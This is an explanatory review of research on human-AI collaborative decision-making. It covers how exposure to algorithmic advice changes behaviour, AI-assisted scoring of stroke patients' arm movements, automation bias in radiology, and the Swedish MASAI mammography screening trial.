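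Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, and hospitals have it with patients who never get a biopsy. Hospitals can deal with it more easily because they can follow up everyone for a year or two and see which patients judged healthy turn out to have cancer.

### How behaviour changes during a study

People do not respond to their hundredth piece of advice as they did to their first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with this. They propose measuring four effects at any given point in a study:

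- The global effect compares people who have had advice on every case so far with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares people who are getting advice for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had advice all along with people who are getting it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the advice after using it all along with people who have never had it.

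The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If advice raises a newcomer's accuracy by ten points but a long-term user's by only four, the immediate effect is ten points, the global effect is four, and the habituation effect is minus six. The long-term user may have started accepting or ignoring all the advice, and interviews may be needed to find out which. If the software is then switched off and her accuracy falls below that of people who never had the advice, the skilling effect is negative, meaning she has lost some of her own ability.

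Many trials show advice on a random half of each person's cases. This is convenient, because every participant serves as her own comparison, but it also gives her only half the exposure that she would have in real use. Wang and Baiocchi work out the consequences for an invented decision maker who agrees with the AI more and more as she gets used to it, whether it is right or wrong. Over a long trial, the estimate of the global effect falls short by

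(share of cases without advice) × (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × (rise in agreement under constant exposure).

If the AI gives advice on half the cases and is right 80% of the time, and agreement rises by 20 points, this comes to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or six percentage points. The trial understates how useful the advice would be, because following an AI that is usually right improves accuracy even when people follow it blindly. If people instead tire of wrong alerts and start to ignore the AI, the same design overstates the advice's usefulness.

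Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, add that the researcher's choices can cause such changes. They modeled a judge who pays more attention to a risk score the more often she sees it, but less when it flags too many people as high risk or when she sees it make mistakes. They ran simulations with data from a Wisconsin bail trial in which a single judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Changing how often the simulated judges saw the score changed its estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men.

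Since Raji and Liu assumed how the judges would behave, the simulations show only how much the design could matter. The researchers who ran the trial had looked for signs that advice in one case affected later ones and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test only shuffled the order of the cases, so it could not detect a judge who paid little attention to the score throughout because she saw it only half the time.

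Giving some people advice on all cases and others on none solves the problem of partial exposure but measures only the global effect. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose also having some participants start receiving advice partway through and others stop. In their simulations of growing agreement, this design needed at least 175 decision makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each case when past exposure had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. Few studies of therapists or judges will reach even the lower number. A small study can still assign advice by person and report the first and last thirds of the session separately.

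### What the meta-analyses add

The average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations that Vaccaro and colleagues reported in 2024 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) comes from 370 results, most of them from before the spread of language models. Decision tasks showed a loss, while tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, although that gain was not statistically significant by itself. Neither the type of participant nor showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers spend less effort on confidence displays and explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI. Only three of the experiments had given people and AI separate parts of a task.

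In the 2026 analysis of generative AI, the shortfall of 0.35 shrank to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments. Several details differ from the 2024 results. People gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Experiments that divided the work between people and the AI had better results on both comparisons. If the finding about crowdworkers holds up, the many experiments that rely on them may understate how much advice helps professionals. But crowdworkers also tend to get different tasks, and the analysis tested each factor separately without correcting for the number of comparisons. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the average gain of 0.53 may be too high.

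The findings on explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. The 2026 result is an improvement over the human alone, while the negative result for explanations without feedback is relative to the better of the human alone and the AI alone. An explanation could persuade a weak decision maker to follow a strong AI more often, which would raise her accuracy but still leave her less accurate than the AI.

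*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. Two-stage experiments may therefore measure reliance well but test a less effective way of using the advice.

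## Stroke rehabilitation: judging the quality of a patient's movement

A stroke often weakens one arm, and patients may spend months in therapy trying to regain its use. To choose exercises, a therapist must judge how well the patient moves. The therapist asks the patient to do a familiar task, such as raising a cup to the mouth, and watches how far the arm gets and how the rest of the body moves to help it.

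Range of motion is how far the arm moves. A patient who brings a cup to his lips has the full range for that task, even if he is slow. Compensation is the use of other parts of the body to make up for the weak arm. He may raise his shoulder, lean back or twist his trunk to get the cup to his lips while hardly using the weak muscles. Therapists also look at smoothness, meaning whether the arm trembles or jerks.

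In *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation*, Ahmed and Rikakis (2026) explain that a patient who has regained control of an arm has a different prognosis and needs different treatment from one who has learned to compensate for lost control. A therapist who mistakes compensation for recovery may stop treating a remaining weakness.

### The scales and why raters differ

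Therapists commonly use two standard tests. The arm section of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment asks the patient to make specific movements and has a maximum score of 66. In the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT), the patient handles everyday objects, for example by gripping a block or pouring water from one glass into another. The therapist scores each task from 0 (the patient can do no part of it) to 3 (the movement is normal). Ahmed and Rikakis criticise both tests for giving patients the same credit whether they succeed by compensating or by moving normally.

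In Ahmed and Rikakis's data, two trained therapists who scored the same recordings differed on 124 of 904 ARAT tasks (13.7%). When they scored the separate phases of a movement, such as the grasp or the release, they differed on 18.1% of segments.

One reason is that there is no single normal movement to compare with. Therapists interviewed for *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* said they first look at the patient's unaffected arm to work out what would be normal for that person. Where the therapist stands also matters. The researchers watched one therapist move to the front, back and side of a patient to collect evidence, and a therapist who stays in front may miss a backward lean.

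Scoring rules can also leave gaps. Under the rules in that study, a patient got 2 points for no compensation, 1 for noticeable compensation in one joint and 0 for noticeable compensation in more than two. A patient who hitches his shoulder and leans back is compensating in two places, so no score covers him. One therapist may give him a 1 and another a 0 without either making a mistake.

Even when therapists agree on a score, they may disagree about the reason for it. Ahmed and Rikakis measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for the task scores but between 0.27 and 0.67 for specific movement faults. Two therapists could both give a patient a score of 2 and then prescribe different exercises.

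### From video to score

The AI in the 2020 study gets its data from a Kinect, a Microsoft depth-sensing camera that estimates the three-dimensional positions of the patient's joints thirty times a second. Software smooths these positions and turns them into measurements called features. For range of motion, the features include the angle of the elbow and the distance between wrist and head. For compensation, they include how far the head, spine and shoulders have moved from their starting positions.

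The software then summarises each feature over the whole exercise by its maximum, minimum, range, average and standard deviation. A neural network takes these numbers and returns a score of 0, 1 or 2 for range of motion, and separate scores for smoothness and compensation. The researchers trained it on movements a therapist had already scored. To test it on patients whose data it had not been trained on, they trained it on 14 of the 15 patients, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each patient.

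The results are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of the AI's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it detects. A perfect score is 100. Over three exercises, the network scored 83 when compared with the therapist's ratings, while simpler methods scored between 70 and 72.

An error at any step affects the final score. If the camera records a shoulder in the wrong position, the features will be wrong. The network also cannot account for a movement that no feature describes. The therapist sees only the score unless the system also shows her the measurements behind it.

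### What therapists asked for

The researchers interviewed nine therapists from five rehabilitation centres before building the system. None of the centres used technology to manage stroke rehabilitation. One had tried a monitoring system but dropped it because it was complicated and took too long. The therapists said a full assessment took so much time that they did one only every two or three months.

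When therapists were unsure of a score, they watched a recording several times or asked a colleague, and they hoped a system could offer another opinion. They also wanted numbers, such as how far a patient had raised his shoulder, because small changes between visits are hard to see. They asked for a comparison of the patient's two arms, pictures of the key moments, and a graph of the wrist's path to help judge smoothness. All of this had to be quick to take in during a session.

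Seven therapists then each assessed 45 videos: 15 without AI help, 15 with the AI's score, and 15 with both the score and the requested analysis. Agreement between the therapists, also measured as F1, was 66 without AI help, 69 with the score, and 71 with both. Only the difference between 66 and 71 was statistically significant.

The study didn't measure whether the therapists' scores were right, so higher agreement could mean that the measurements helped them see the movement more clearly, or that they were all following the same AI. With the full analysis, the therapists watched the video of the patient for 47 seconds on average instead of 79, although the whole assessment took 16 seconds longer. One therapist said she had started to replay videos less and rely more on the analysis.

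The same therapist also noticed that the AI's compensation scores were sometimes wrong for a patient who leaned to the side, and that its analysis did not include sideways lean. She decided to trust the range-of-motion scores more than the compensation scores. A person can learn to catch this kind of systematic error, and she could find it because the system displayed the features it had used.

### Lee and Chew's experiment with counterfactual explanations

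Min Hun Lee, the first author of the 2020 study, later tested whether explanations help people reject wrong scores. In the 2023 experiment, Lee and Chew compared two versions of the system. Both showed the AI's score and a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected arms on the three most influential features. The second version added written counterfactual explanations. For a patient with a full range of motion, for example, it showed how much smaller the shoulder and elbow movements would have to be for the AI's score to change from 2 to 0.

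Lee and Chew expected the counterfactuals to make people think harder. A list of important features mostly gives people reasons to accept a score, while a counterfactual makes them consider what a movement with a different score would look like.

The seven therapists and ten laypeople, all of them university students, used both versions in random order. With each version they assessed eight videos, first alone and then with the AI's output, which was wrong in five of the eight.

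| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of F1 after wrong outputs, features only | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Loss of F1 after wrong outputs, counterfactuals added | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Drop in agreement with wrong outputs when counterfactuals were added | 11 of 35 decisions | 28 of 50 decisions |
| Drop in agreement with right outputs when counterfactuals were added | 6 of 21 decisions | 4 of 30 decisions |
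| Time per decision, features only | 49 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Time per decision, counterfactuals added | 70 seconds | 80 seconds |

Wrong AI outputs worsened the laypeople's assessments more than the therapists', with either kind of explanation. An experiment that tested only students would have overstated the effect on therapists, at least on this task.

The abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21%. But that figure is the drop in all wrong decisions, 29 out of 136, so it also includes wrong decisions made when the AI was right. Laypeople made 24 fewer wrong decisions, and therapists made five fewer.

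The feature chart also made participants agree with each other more when the AI was wrong, by 1.4 points among therapists and 8 among laypeople, because they were converging on the same wrong answer. If therapists' scores become more consistent after a clinic introduces such a system, the clinic therefore cannot conclude that the scores have improved.

Participants rated their trust in the system at 74 out of 100 with features only and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the second rating better calibrated because the AI was right in 37.5% of cases. But participants may have trusted the system less because they disliked the counterfactuals. They found that version less useful, more frustrating and more work, and were less willing to use it. If dislike lowered their ratings, they might have given a similar rating to an AI that was right 80% of the time, and 45 would then have been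 a poor estimate.

### When counterfactuals would do more harm than good

The therapists' results look more like general distrust of the AI than better judgement. With counterfactuals, they agreed with wrong outputs in 31% fewer decisions and with right outputs in 29% fewer. The laypeople became more selective, agreeing with wrong outputs in 56% fewer decisions and with right outputs in 13% fewer.

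Whether counterfactuals help therapists depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, adding counterfactuals prevents (1 − *p*) × 11/35 errors per case and causes *p* × 6/21. At these rates, counterfactuals help only if *p* is below about 0.52. If the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, they prevent about six errors and cause about 23.

Lee and Chew did not make this calculation, and it extrapolates far from a small sample. If the therapists had rejected four more correct outputs instead of six, the break-even point would be 62%. The calculation also assumes that therapists would behave the same way at other error rates, and they may not.

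Another reason for caution is that some of the difference in the counts may have existed before anyone saw the AI's output. The counts compare final answers between the two versions of the system, while the F1 losses compare each person's answers before and after seeing the AI. The counts show a much larger effect. Among laypeople, agreement with wrong outputs fell by 28 out of 50 decisions, but the F1 losses with the two versions were only four points apart.

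Still, the AI in this experiment was right only half the time, and no clinic would knowingly install one like that. Before Lee and Chew selected cases for the experiment, their network had an F1 of 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation. A hospital should therefore test counterfactuals at a realistic error rate before relying on this experiment to add them to a system.

### Introducing the AI to therapists

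Therapists might also rely on an AI more appropriately if they learned its strengths and weaknesses before using it. For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed four students and 12 health professionals, ten of whom were stroke therapists, about how to introduce such a system. The researchers explained how the AI worked, what data it had learned from and how well it performed, then asked for reactions.

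After the explanation of how the AI worked, each participant looked at measurements from a new patient and predicted the AI's three outputs. Only three of the 16 participants got all three right, and two got none right. People who reported more experience with technology did no better, so a manager cannot assume that staff with more of this experience will supervise the AI better.

Most participants could not say how accurate the AI should be, because they didn't know what an F1 score meant in practice. Those who named a figure wanted between 80% and 90%. One would accept 70% to 80% for a system that a therapist uses as a reference, but wanted at least 95% if it worked alone. A lower standard for a reference makes sense only if therapists catch its errors, and the therapists in Lee and Chew's study missed many of them.

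The participants preferred a comparison with something familiar, such as how often two therapists agree. They also wanted to know how much time the AI would save and how it performed on difficult or borderline patients. Several asked for a trial period, because they learn to trust a new colleague by working together. Others wanted regular audits after the trial, both of the AI's performance and of how therapists used it.

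Therapists ranked similar past cases first among the kinds of explanation that would help them most at the start. In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) added such cases to the system and tested it with 16 therapists. The screen showed the current patient as a point on a map, surrounded by the five patients whose movements the AI treated as most similar. Therapists could open a picture of each of these patients and see how well the AI had scored that patient and how far human raters had agreed.

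Each therapist assessed eight cases with the usual feature chart and eight with both the chart and the similar cases. Half the AI's outputs were wrong. When they were wrong, the therapists' F1 fell from 79 to 68 with the chart only, and from 86 to 79 with the similar cases. The loss was smaller with the similar cases (seven points instead of 11), but so was the gain when the AI was right (one point instead of four). Across all cases, the therapists did slightly worse with the AI than without it in both conditions.

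The similar cases may have helped a little, and therapists took 45 seconds per assessment with them instead of 60. But the therapists' unaided F1 was already five points higher in that condition. Final decisions were right about equally often, 89.6% of the time with the similar cases and 88.9% without. The interactive map also confused some therapists, so it needed its own explanation.

### Distance-based confidence scores

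A system can also show the therapist a confidence level for each score. This is usually the probability that the network assigns to its chosen answer, but that probability can be high even when the answer is wrong, especially for an unusual patient. Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, tested a measure based on distance instead. The network represents each movement as a point, with similar movements close together. Their method measures how far the point for a new patient's movement lies from the average point for each score, and assigns higher confidence to a score whose average point is closer.

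The researchers first tested the method without users. They replaced every prediction below a confidence threshold with a therapist's score and averaged the results over thresholds from 0 to 1. For stroke patients, distance-based confidence gave an F1 of 92, compared with 85 for ordinary probabilities.

That comparison may make the new method look better than it is. With three possible scores, the published formula cannot give a confidence above about 58%. At every higher threshold, the test would have replaced all the AI's predictions with the therapist's scores, which count as perfect. A fairer test would compare the methods when each sends the same number of cases to the therapist.

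Lee and Tok then recruited 29 people for an experiment with a 2×2 design, which varied two things at once. Nine were therapists with over a year of stroke experience, and the other 20 were students or health workers with little or none. Two of the 20 were later excluded. One group explored confidence thresholds before choosing which cases to delegate to the AI, and the other chose without doing so. In the interface's example, setting the threshold at 60% showed that the AI had been right in only 55% of earlier cases where its confidence was above that level.

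Everyone assessed 14 cases with each of the two kinds of confidence score. The distance-based version also included a map of similar patients, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the map from the effect of the new scores.

After seeing the AI's output, participants made the right decision 74% of the time with distance-based scores and 66% of the time with ordinary ones. Much of this difference existed before they saw the output, when their accuracy was 71% in the first condition and 67% in the second. Among therapists, the whole difference existed beforehand, and accuracy then fell from 80% to 77% with distance-based scores and from 71% to 69% with ordinary ones.

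The less experienced participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 72% with distance-based scores. The AI was right in about three quarters of these decisions, so both groups moved closer to its accuracy, which for the therapists meant a decline. Lee and Tok describe the overall rise from 71% to 74% as complementary, but it only made participants about as accurate as the AI alone.

Distance-based scores also didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes. People agreed with wrong outputs in 13% of all decisions with ordinary scores and 14% with distance-based ones. The improvement came from less underreliance, as people rejected right outputs in 12% of decisions instead of 21%. Distance-based scores are therefore worth having if a clinic's therapists tend to ignore the AI's correct advice, but not as a way to protect patients from its mistakes.

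Exploring thresholds beforehand made little difference to accuracy. Participants who did so agreed with wrong outputs in slightly fewer of their decisions, by two to four percentage points, but only three of the 12 were therapists. The 12 also took 285 seconds longer on the task with the AI than without it, while the others were 82 seconds faster with it.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. With distance-based scores, participants reportedly changed 40% of their decisions from wrong to right and 18% from right to wrong. That would raise accuracy by 22 percentage points, but it rose by three.

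### xAARA and the use of several raters

Min Hun Lee's studies all used recordings of the same 15 patients. Ahmed and Rikakis had a larger and more varied group for xAARA, which scores the ARAT using video from three synchronised cameras. They enrolled 105 stroke survivors aged 23 to 93 and analysed 788 exercises by the 88 whose recordings had complete ratings.

They also treated disagreement between therapists as information. Two of five therapists independently scored the whole task and each phase in every recording, and marked specific faults in the movement. xAARA combines 692 small models into one assessment with the same structure, and passes uncertain cases back to a clinician. Its task scores matched the clinicians' consensus in 94.2% of exercises, and its phase scores in 81.3%.

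On the 124 tasks where the two therapists differed, the system's score always matched one of theirs. Ahmed and Rikakis take this as a sign that a clinician would defend the system's score. But the test is easy to pass, because two of the four possible scores count as correct. Random guessing would succeed half the time, and a model that predicted only high scores for a high-scoring patient would do much better.

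When the two therapists disagreed about a task, the system agreed with one of them 69% of the time and with the other 31%. A simpler way of combining the models agreed with the second therapist 98% of the time. Both versions matched one of the two therapists in every case, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden the fact that the simpler one had in effect adopted one person's judgement.

After an hour's training, four clinicians who had not helped develop xAARA each reviewed 100 of its assessments. They agreed with nearly all of its scores of 0, 1 and 2, but on average with only 67% of its 3s. One clinician agreed with 47% of the 3s. All four said they would be willing to adopt the system.

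Ahmed and Rikakis did not compare decisions made with and without AI. The reviewers saw the system's score and said whether they agreed, so the study doesn't show what scores they would have given unaided or how many wrong scores they accepted. Their agreement supports the system's accuracy only to the extent that they checked the scores independently. Other new systems have had even less testing with people. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseAware*, present a model for scoring squats as a tool for clinicians to review, but they recruited no clinicians to try it.

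### Dangers particular to this field

An AI can score compensation as recovery. If it learns from a scale that gives full credit for getting the cup to the mouth, a patient can improve his score by leaning further. Scoring compensation separately, as Lee's systems do, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because Lee and Chew's network was weaker at judging compensation. The outside clinicians' doubts about xAARA's ratings of 3 point to a similar problem, since a 3 means normal movement and subtle compensation is easiest to miss when a patient moves almost normally. Anyone testing such a system should include patients who complete the task by compensating, and report the errors on them separately.

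One therapist's habits can also become the standard. In Lee's experiments, the ground truth came from a therapist who had met the patients and tested their arms before scoring the videos, while the participants had only the videos. Some of their "errors" may have been reasonable readings of what they could see, and some of the AI's "right" answers may have reproduced that therapist's threshold for a noticeable lean. If a hospital then gives the AI to all its therapists, their scores may drift towards that one therapist's judgement.

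Researchers who collect ratings from several therapists should keep the separate scores. They could then report how participants did on cases where the raters agreed, and treat the disputed cases as having more than one acceptable answer. They could also compare how much the AI disagrees with therapists to how much therapists disagree with each other.

The small number of patients limits what any of Lee's experiments can show. The cup exercise produced 300 videos, but ten recordings of one man lifting a cup show much the same movement. Thirteen of the 15 patients were men. The health professionals whom Lee and colleagues interviewed asked for a better balance of sex, age and race, and for more information on the severity of the stroke and on spasticity, a stiffness that changes how the arm moves. With more therapists, the results would be more precise but would still come from the same 15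 patients. Even xAARA needs testing at other sites, as Ahmed and Rikakis acknowledge.

Patients have had little say in what these systems measure. The 2020 system was based on what therapists wanted, and its 15 patients only provided movement data. Two stroke survivors helped design xAARA's recording and rating system. Patients may not want what a movement score rewards. A woman who had her stroke six years ago may be happy to lean back if it lets her drink without help, while someone three weeks after a stroke may prefer to struggle with the weak arm in the hope of regaining its use. The same compensation score would mean different things for these two patients, and a therapist can learn this only by asking them what they want.

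In the onboarding interviews, two therapists said that better health outcomes for patients would be a good reason to use AI. None of these experiments followed patients to see whether AI-assisted assessments led to better treatment.

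## Medical diagnosis from images

A biopsy can show whether some diagnoses from images are correct, whereas researchers in stroke rehabilitation could compare a therapist's score only with another therapist's opinion. Researchers have also tested AI on patients in ordinary screening clinics, and the results were much better than one would expect from most experiments on advice.

### How radiologists read scans and where AI enters

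A radiologist usually starts with a request from the doctor who ordered the scan. She searches the image for anything abnormal, then uses the patient's history to decide what it is. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

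A doctor reading an X-ray can miss an abnormality, or see it and misjudge it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) chose some of the X-rays in *Do as AI say* to test for known errors. Doctors often overlook disease behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, and they can mistake overlapping ribs for a small growth.

Breast screening works differently because most women who attend have no symptoms. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). They clear the woman or recall her for more tests, and discuss difficult cases at a joint meeting.

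AI can sort the scans before anyone reads them, so that the riskiest get more attention. It can advise the radiologist during the reading by marking suspicious regions or giving a probability of disease. It can also replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan, acting as an independent second reader. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm tested this last use. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, one radiologist with AI performed about as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives.

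### A screening example

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the reader flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the disease.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have breast cancer, a prevalence of 1%. A radiologist can recall only women with fairly clear signs of cancer, or also recall those with fainter signs.

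| | Recalls on clear signs | Also recalls on faint signs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Cancers found | 80 | 90 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy women recalled | 495 | 990 |
| Share of recalled women who have cancer | 14% | 8% |

Recalling women on faint signs finds ten more cancers but sends 495 more healthy women for tests, about 50 for each extra cancer. Overall accuracy is almost useless here because a radiologist who cleared everyone would be correct for about 99% of the women and find no cancer. If AI advice only makes radiologists more willing to recall women, they will find more cancers without getting better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

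Experiments often use a much higher proportion of images showing disease than a clinic would see, because otherwise each participant would have to read hundreds of images to see a few cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer. In such a set, 94% of the women the stricter radiologist in the example flagged would have cancer, instead of 14%. A radiologist who notices how common cancer is in the experiment may also flag more women than she would at work.

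### Experiments with planted errors

Gaube and colleagues tested whether doctors recognise bad advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but some participants read that they came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

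Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source had no significant effect on how accurate their diagnoses were. Both the radiologists and the other doctors were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong. The published figures imply that radiologists rejected wrong advice about half the time, and the other doctors about 38% of the time.

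Gaube's group calls doctors "susceptible" if they accepted both wrong suggestions, as 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the others did. This is weak evidence that some doctors are much more gullible than their colleagues. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, 25% would accept both by luck alone. At the other doctors' higher acceptance rate, 39% would.

The doctors would probably have made some of the errors without advice, but the experiment couldn't measure how many because nobody diagnosed the patients without it. On the other hand, the scoring was generous, because a doctor who rejected a wrong suggestion received credit for a correct diagnosis even if her own diagnosis was also wrong.

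In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the advice, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

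| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists mainly when the suggestions were wrong, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of those ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to needless tests in a clinic.

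These percentages are poor predictors of error rates in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and did not test a working product. A wrong category also doesn't always harm the patient. Categories 1 and 2 both mean that the breast shows nothing malignant, so confusing them may make no difference to her care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with radiologists in training, addresses this by grouping the categories by what the doctor would do next.

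*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a later experiment in which nine readers searched the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This is fairly good evidence that beginners are more vulnerable to false alarms, but with only 30 readings per group, it does not show that experts are immune.

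Beginners may also benefit most from good advice. In the mammography experiment, they were nearly as accurate as the experts when the suggestion was right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a similar benefit for doctors who are not radiologists. A hospital that gives AI to its least experienced staff may therefore see the largest average improvement and the most harm from the AI's mistakes.

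Doctors can become more confident in a diagnosis without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training gave their reasons for revising their answers after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

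### Why radiologists did not gain from a more accurate AI

Agarwal and colleagues gave 227 professional radiologists predictions from a real AI, with no planted errors. The AI had been trained on more than 220,000 chest X-rays. The radiologists diagnosed patients from the X-ray alone, or with the patient's history, the AI's probabilities, or both added. One group of 33 saw every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. The ground truth was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

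The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it dates from 2019 and used no information except the X-ray. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average, and readings took 4% longer. The patient's history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answers. Offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results.

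On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of disease, or when they had been unsure. They did worse when it gave a middling probability, or when they had been confident that the disease was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal's group estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Their model uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that lets separate pieces of evidence be added together:

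log-odds of final estimate = 0.88 × log-odds of own estimate + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

A radiologist who combined her own evidence with the AI's perfectly would give each a weight of 1 and count only the evidence the AI added to what she already knew. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI supplies new evidence that should multiply the odds by four. She should then move to even odds, or 50%. With the estimated weights, she would move only to about 30%.

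Giving the AI's prediction too little weight would waste good advice but would not by itself make anyone's decisions worse. The harm came from radiologists also treating the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients and the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, this is a warning, because it is three times the usual rate. But if the radiologist has already seen the same faint shadow and put the chance at 40%, the AI's figure probably adds no new information, and may even be a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas someone combining the evidence perfectly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the two readings as independent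 would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction.

Their finding that radiologists give AI too little weight seems to conflict with Dratsch's finding that they follow its mistakes. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference. Radiologists can easily discount a probability, but they are more inclined to agree with a specific category, especially after ten correct suggestions in a row. Both findings can also be true, because someone who usually gives the AI too little weight can still follow it when it is wrong.

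The results on experience differ too. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI. They also cite Martin (2026), who found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. Experience may help radiologists reject plainly wrong suggestions but not help them combine a probability with their own judgement.

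Agarwal's group concludes that most patients should be diagnosed either by a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction or by the AI alone. This conclusion assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes, and the experiment did not test whether training or long use of the AI would correct them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial changed both the number of radiologists who read each mammogram and what they saw. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to the usual reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the new procedure.

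The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the AI's marks on suspicious regions were hidden by default, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on at the end of the reading. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

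Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening fails to detect and that doctors then diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
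| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false positives. The percentage of time saved may differ.

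Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. This is strong evidence that reducing the number of readings did not cause many more cancers to be missed, but not that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers.

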